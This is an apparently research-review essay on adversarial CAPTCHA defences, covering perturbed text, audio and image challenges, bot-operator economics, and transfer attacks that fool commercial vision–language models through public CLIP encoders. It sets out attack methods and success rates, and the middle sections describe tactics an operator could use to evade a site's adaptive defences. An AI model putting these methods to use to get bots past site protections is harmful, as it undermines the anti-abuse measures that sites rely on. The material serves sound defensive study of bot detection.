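| ResNet50 | 98.2% | 10.9% |
| LeNet | 100% | 7.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 2.4% |
| DenseNet169 | 100% | 2.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 1.8% |
| VGG19 | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that labelling is a costly and difficult way to beat their system, because the site can change its backgrounds. I think the results mostly show that the networks were badly trained. The system uses 55 different characters, so random guessing would get 1.8% right, and four of the six networks did no better or only slightly better. Of those four, VGG19 didn't even learn its training examples, and the other three memorised theirs without learning anything that helped on a new background.

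AlexNet and DenseNet169 had done better, at about 7% and 6%, in the earlier test where they trained only on ordinary characters. A sensible operator would fine-tune its working solver rather than replace it with a worse one, and would probably use more than 1,000 examples (about 18 per character). The simulated operator in advCAPTCHA had 100 times as many.

The change of background may also have reduced the networks' accuracy more than the perturbations did. LeNet read 21.6% of characters on one new background and none on another. Separating the two effects would require testing the same networks on new challenges with familiar backgrounds, or on unperturbed characters with new backgrounds.

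For ordinary challenges, other researchers have found that a solver already trained to recognise text needs only a few labels to improve greatly on a new scheme. Boštík and colleagues summarise an experiment in which a solver trained on synthetic text solved almost none of a new scheme's challenges, but 50% to 97% after fine-tuning on 500 labelled examples, depending on the scheme. Ousat et al. (2024) likewise report that solvers often fail on unfamiliar schemes, but that a modest dataset can be enough to train one. Perturbed challenges may well need more labels, but new backgrounds will probably stop protecting a site once an operator has spent a few dollars on labels.

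### What would a real operator do?

The simulations assume that labels are free and that the operator's only option is to retrain. A real operator can also pay people to solve the challenges, which limits how much a better solver is worth. If a human solution costs 0.15 cents, the operator has no reason to pay more than that for an automated one.

Retraining in the advCAPTCHA simulation raised the solve rate from 7% to 43%, which is 360 more solutions per 1,000 attempts. Buying those 360 solutions from people would cost 54 cents, so an operator who spends $150 on labels has to make about 278,000 attempts to break even before the site responds. With fewer attempts, sending the difficult challenges to people would be cheaper. This estimate ignores computing costs, which would raise the break-even number.

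A fast response from the site can thus make retraining unprofitable even if the solve rate never gets close to zero. But the labels add no cost if the operator needs the human solutions anyway. It can use workers to get its bots in for the first few days, save the workers' accepted answers, and train the solver on them.

Failed attempts cost money too, because the bot needs computing time and fresh network addresses. At a solve rate of 12%, a bot needs about 8.3 attempts per entry, while a worker with a pass rate of 85.5% needs about 1.2. At GeeTest's price, people are therefore cheaper than the bot if attempts cost more than about $0.21 per 1,000. At a solve rate of 43%, that threshold rises to about $1.30 per 1,000. Better perturbations raise an operator's costs only until human labour becomes cheaper, after which their main effect is to shift the solving from bots to people.

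Operators may also be able to get labels from a vision–language model, as Salman and Bicakci did for their picture solver. If the model could read even some of a site's perturbed challenges, the operator could submit its answers and keep the ones the site accepted. Those labels would be clean even though the model makes mistakes.

An operator that knows the site is harvesting its answers could also hold back its best solver. It could use an old solver for everyday traffic, so the site keeps training its surrogate on outdated mistakes, and save the retrained one for a day when it needs many entries. At a 43% success rate, 100,000 attempts in one day would let in 43,000 bots before a site that adjusts its challenges weekly had changed any of them. The surrogate can't learn from a solver that hasn't appeared yet, so the site would need a limit on attempts or an alarm for sudden jumps in the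 number of correct answers.

How much this matters depends on what the operator wants from the site. GeeTest suggests that hiring solvers may cost more than it earns in brute-force attacks, where a bot makes a huge number of guesses and most are worthless. Hired solvers are a much bigger threat when the operator has passwords from a data breach, because each login attempt is more likely to be valuable.

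## Does the method carry over to audio and multimodal solvers?

Perturbations carry over to larger solvers. Speech recognisers mistranscribe perturbed recordings, and in 2026 several teams fooled recent commercial vision–language models with perturbations computed on small public models. However, there is little evidence about retraining a surrogate on a large model's answers, which none of the studies cited here does. None of them tests perturbations on an agent that operates a browser, either.

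### Perturbing speech

Many sites offer an audio challenge to visitors who can't see the pictures. A bot can choose the audio version too, so a weak audio challenge lets it bypass a strong visual one. In *aaeCAPTCHA*, Hossen and Hei (2022) cite an attack that solved about 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges with online speech-to-text services. To defend against such attacks, they perturb the recordings.

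Their surrogate is DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla. A recording is a long list of numbers that trace the sound wave, but DeepSpeech first converts it into a compact description of its frequencies:

1. The program cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames.
2. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a frame contains.
3. A filter groups the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, and a logarithm compresses the differences in loudness.
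4. A cosine transform reduces the result to a set of coefficients for each frame.

The site sends out audio, so it must work out how each sample of the original waveform affects the loss. Hossen and Hei used a differentiable version of these four steps, so the gradient could pass from the recogniser's output back to the waveform. They then raised the CTC loss with the iterative method, as a site can for text, taking 50 steps of size 40 and limiting the total change to each sample to 350, on a scale with a maximum of 32,768. The speech had about 39 times as much energy as the added noise.

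The test used 500 audiobook clips of 6 to 12 words, and a recogniser had to get every word right to pass:

| Recogniser | Original clips solved | Perturbed clips solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (the surrogate) | 66.0% | 0% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 68.6% | 0.4% |
| Wave2Letter+ | 71.4% | 0.4% |
| Lingvo | 82.2% | 0.4% |
| Kaldi | 59.2% | 0.4% |
| Jasper | 84.4% | 4.4% |
| IBM Watson | 63.8% | 5.6% |
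| Wit.ai | 68.0% | 12.2% |
| Google Cloud | 61.6% | 17.6% |

The attack transferred very well to most of the open recognisers and much less well to the three commercial services. The open models had trained on the same collection of audiobooks as the surrogate, which probably made them easier to fool. The commercial figures better indicate what a site would face, and all three are well above the 1.5% ceiling. Google's service got about two thirds of the words right on perturbed clips, so it would pass more often on a site that accepted answers with a wrong word or two.

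People found the perturbed clips harder as well. In a test with 100 paid online workers, the pass rate fell from 85% to 74%, compared with a fall of about four points for advCAPTCHA's pictures. The median time stayed at about 28 seconds. The workers came from a general crowdsourcing site, so the test doesn't show how well audio challenges work for people with visual impairments, who depend on them most.

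Hossen and Hei also simulated an operator that knows the site's method and surrogate and trains its solver on clips it has perturbed itself. Jasper's solve rate rose from 4.4% to 34.8%, and four other open recognisers reached 13% to 21%. The site then trained DeepSpeech on perturbed clips in the same way and used it to compute new perturbations. Jasper's solve rate fell to 13.6%, and the other four fell below 7%.

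The site achieved this without using any of the solvers' answers, so much of the improvement after retraining in advCAPTCHA's simulation may also have come simply from having a new surrogate. A site should still be able to use feedback from audio solvers. A transcription is a string, so the site could use it as a label for the CTC loss, and nine words contain more information about a solver than four characters do.

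*Attacks as Defenses* (2022) reports a much lower solve rate for another audio method. Black-box recognisers recovered the text of fewer than 0.01% of its challenges, compared with 36% and 48% for two earlier methods. Both audio papers date from 2022, so they don't cover the recognisers and audio–language models available to operators today.

### Perturbing the picture's embedding

A vision–language model can describe the same picture in thousands of acceptable ways, so there is no single correct string to compute a loss against. Recent attacks avoid this problem by targeting the *vision encoder*, which turns a picture into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. Typically, a language model then uses the embeddings to write an answer. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so a perturbation that moves the embeddings far enough should change the answer, however the model words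 it.

The surrogates are public encoders, usually versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the problem as

minimise Σ_j W_j · D(f_j(x′), f_j(x_t)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original picture, x′ the perturbed one and x_t a picture of something else. Each f_j is a surrogate encoder with weight W_j. The distance D is often one minus the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings.

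Suppose an encoder gives a picture of a bus the embedding (1, 0) and a picture of a cat (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so their cosine distance is 0.4. If a perturbation moves the bus's embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the similarity rises to 0.96 and the distance falls to 0.04. A language model that received this embedding would probably describe a cat.

Yuan and colleagues also filter the gradient at every step, keeping its coarse components and weakening its fine detail, because they think most surrogate-specific directions come from that detail. Shao and colleagues blurred the gradient for text challenges for a similar reason. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, Yuan and colleagues' method beat the strongest earlier method by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6.

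*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses three CLIP encoders, but compares embeddings from several late layers instead of only the last. It adds a penalty for perturbations that work unevenly across the surrogates. For example, the method prefers a perturbation that scores 0.7 on all three encoders to one that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, even though both average 0.7.

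The method fooled ten commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, and it computed the perturbations without querying the models. M-Attack, a 2025 method that uses the same three surrogates, reached 36.2%, so the improvement came from the method rather than better surrogates.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used eight public encoders and tested their attack with and without queries to the target:

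| Attack | Targets and success rates |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, no queries | GPT-5.4: 77.2%; Claude 4.6: 81.6%; Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, no queries | GPT-5: 93%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64%; Gemini-3.5-Flash: 81% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 121 queries per picture | GPT-5: 97%; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 70%; Gemini-3.5-Flash: 85% |

The two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable. Both count an attack as successful if the target model describes the perturbed picture much as it describes the picture of something else, but Nie and colleagues require a similarity score above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accept 0.3. M-Attack fooled GPT-5 96% of the time in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's study, but fooled GPT-5.4 only 29.1% of the time in Nie and colleagues' study.

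A wrong description isn't quite the same as a failed CAPTCHA. Nie and colleagues came closest to testing the latter when they asked six commercial models questions about perturbed photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, even though the perturbations weren't made for those questions, but 16.1% is still more than ten times the ceiling. A site could require correct answers about three pictures, which would cut the solve rate to about 0.4% if errors were independent.

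Reasoning for longer didn't reliably protect the model from the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. If the encoder already represents a bus as something like a cat, further reasoning starts from that error.

A CAPTCHA site could probably do better than these figures. All the attacks in the table aimed for a particular wrong answer and kept the change to each pixel below 16/255, or about 0.063, while Robust Text CAPTCHA allows 0.1. Doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised Nie and colleagues' average success rate on six models from 47.7% to 81.4%.

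These results are hard to apply to text challenges, though. The attacks change what a photograph seems to show, and CLIP embeddings capture that kind of meaning well. Making a model read a Q as an O requires a much more specific error, and none of these studies attempted it.

### Can a site still learn from the answers?

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy come closest to using feedback. Their method covers parts of a picture, has the target describe what remains, and measures how much the answers change to map the regions that affect them most. It then concentrates the perturbation on those regions and gives more weight to surrogates whose attention matches the map, but it never updates the surrogates' parameters.

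Most of the improvement from using a map did not require the target's own answers. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded 19% of the time without a map, 64% with a map from Qwen3-VL, an open model, and 70% with a map from Claude's own answers. With only 100 pictures per target, the six-point difference between the two maps could be due to chance.

That helps a site, because it couldn't collect the target's map anyway. It would have to show a bot the same picture about a hundred times with different parts covered, and get the bot to write descriptions. But a site can query an open model as often as it likes.

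Retraining a surrogate to match a very large model is harder because each answer provides little information. A four-character answer provides at most about 21 bits, and a choice among four pictures provides at most 2. Even 100,000 such choices provide at most 25 kilobytes, while a surrogate similar in size to the solver could have billions of parameters to adjust.

An agent's wrong answer is also harder to interpret. A CRNN that answers 7KOM has misread a character, but an agent that clicks the wrong picture may have misread the image, misunderstood the instruction or missed its target on the screen. If the site trained a vision encoder to reproduce all three kinds of mistake, the encoder could learn errors that the solver's encoder never makes, which would make its gradient less useful for attacking the solver.

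A poor surrogate gradient can even help the solver. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that a perturbation transfers when the direction that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. Suppose the site follows the surrogate's gradient and brightens two pixels by 0.1 each, but the solver's gradient for those pixels is (1, −2). The solver's loss changes by about 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1, so the picture becomes slightly easier for the solver.

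But the site may not need to build a surrogate from the bot's answers. Vision encoders are expensive to train, so many bots are likely to share a few public ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the encoders used in several open models, two of which, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use the same version of CLIP. If a bot runs on one of these models, the site can download its exact encoder. Zhang and colleagues call this partial access *gray-box*, between having the whole solver and having none of it.

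Feedback could then help the site choose among existing models, much as BASES uses a target's responses only to weight its surrogates. With eight candidate encoders, the site could prepare perturbations that each fool only one of them and see which kind makes a bot fail. Identifying one encoder out of eight takes only three bits of information, but the site would need more than three answers because solvers also fail for other reasons.

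Some evidence suggests that choosing and weighting surrogates helps. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the weighting, their success rate fell by 13 or 14 points on every target, though the weights also depend on how each encoder divides a picture into patches. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, likewise select a small, changing set of surrogates from a large pool of encoders to produce one perturbation that works on many pictures. Reusing such a perturbation would be risky for a CAPTCHA site, because a solver's operator could estimate it by averaging many challenges and then subtract it.

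A bot's operator can respond by switching models, which may take only a line of code if the bot calls a commercial service. The site would then have to notice the switch and choose a new encoder to attack. Its best protection is probably to attack several encoders at once, as Nie and colleagues do, and use feedback only to adjust the mixture.

A browser agent may work from a screenshot that its software has resized, so a perturbation has to still work after resizing. The agent may also read the page's code, and perturbing a picture doesn't change any text there. These are reasons to test perturbations on real agents before relying on results from models that received the picture directly.

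### Changing the task

A site can choose a task that the models are bad at instead of making a familiar task harder. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) favors this approach, arguing that adversarial noise often transfers poorly and that a model with better vision can easily defeat it. The later results on commercial models count against the claim about poor transfer, at least for photographs.

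IllusionCAPTCHA hides a word or a familiar object in a scene. For example, an image generator might draw a forest whose trees and shadows form the Eiffel Tower. The system makes 50 versions and keeps the one least similar to the original picture of the tower. The visitor then chooses among four descriptions. One names the hidden object, and the other three describe the scene, some at length to make a language model more likely to choose them.

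GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of 30 challenges, and each time they picked the option the designers had predicted. Of 23 people, 20 passed on their first attempt. But a model that solves about 10% of such challenges could still fail all 30, and both models are now old.

A more basic weakness of the format is that a bot picking one of the four options at random passes 25% of the time, which is more often than these models did. An operator who knows the design could do better still by choosing the odd one out, since the other three options describe the same scene. A site could fix this by adding more options and several plausible hidden objects, but it would then need to test both people and models again.

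*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) introduces 27 types of puzzle designed for agents that operate a browser. In one, the visitor counts circles that are visible only because the dots inside them move differently from the background, so no single screenshot shows them. Others involve dragging jigsaw pieces into place or clicking red dots before they disappear. A program generates nearly all of the puzzles along with their answers, so the site can make as many as it needs.

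| Who attempted the puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|
| People with a computing background | 98.8% |
| Eight people without one | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% |

The gap between people and agents is far larger than in the advCAPTCHA trial, partly because Liu and colleagues kept only puzzle types that Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of the time in a pilot test. The first group of people took 31 seconds on average, about three times as long as for advCAPTCHA's perturbed text. A participant in their eighties solved only two thirds of the puzzles.

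Agents often failed because they chose the wrong action, such as clicking "Submit" without dragging any jigsaw pieces. That kind of weakness can disappear quickly. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each puzzle type, its overall solve rate only doubled to 6.4%, but its rate on the red-dot puzzle rose from 15% to 100%. If a site chose among the 27 types at random, a bot that could solve only red dots would pass 3.7% of the time, and more often if it could ask for a different puzzle.

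Older puzzles show how fast the gap can close. In Ding and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved none of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor rearranges a board to complete a line, without a step-by-step prompt and at most 17% with one. About a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reported that leading models solved 80% to 90% of Bingo puzzles. The results for the new puzzles only go up to GPT-5.2, and stronger models released since then may be able to solve them.

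Cost is also an obstacle for the operator, though probably a temporary one. GPT-5.2 used about $3,100 of computing on 135 puzzles and solved eight, or roughly $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.39 per success. These puzzles take longer than GeeTest's, but even if human solvers charged many times the GeeTest price of 0.15 cents per challenge, they would be much cheaper than either model.

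Feedback is still useful when the site changes the task. The site can see which types of puzzle suspected bots have started to solve and stop using those types, and it needs no surrogate or gradient to do this. But replacing a puzzle type takes design work and new tests on people, while aaeCAPTCHA's server perturbed a new audio challenge in less than half a second.
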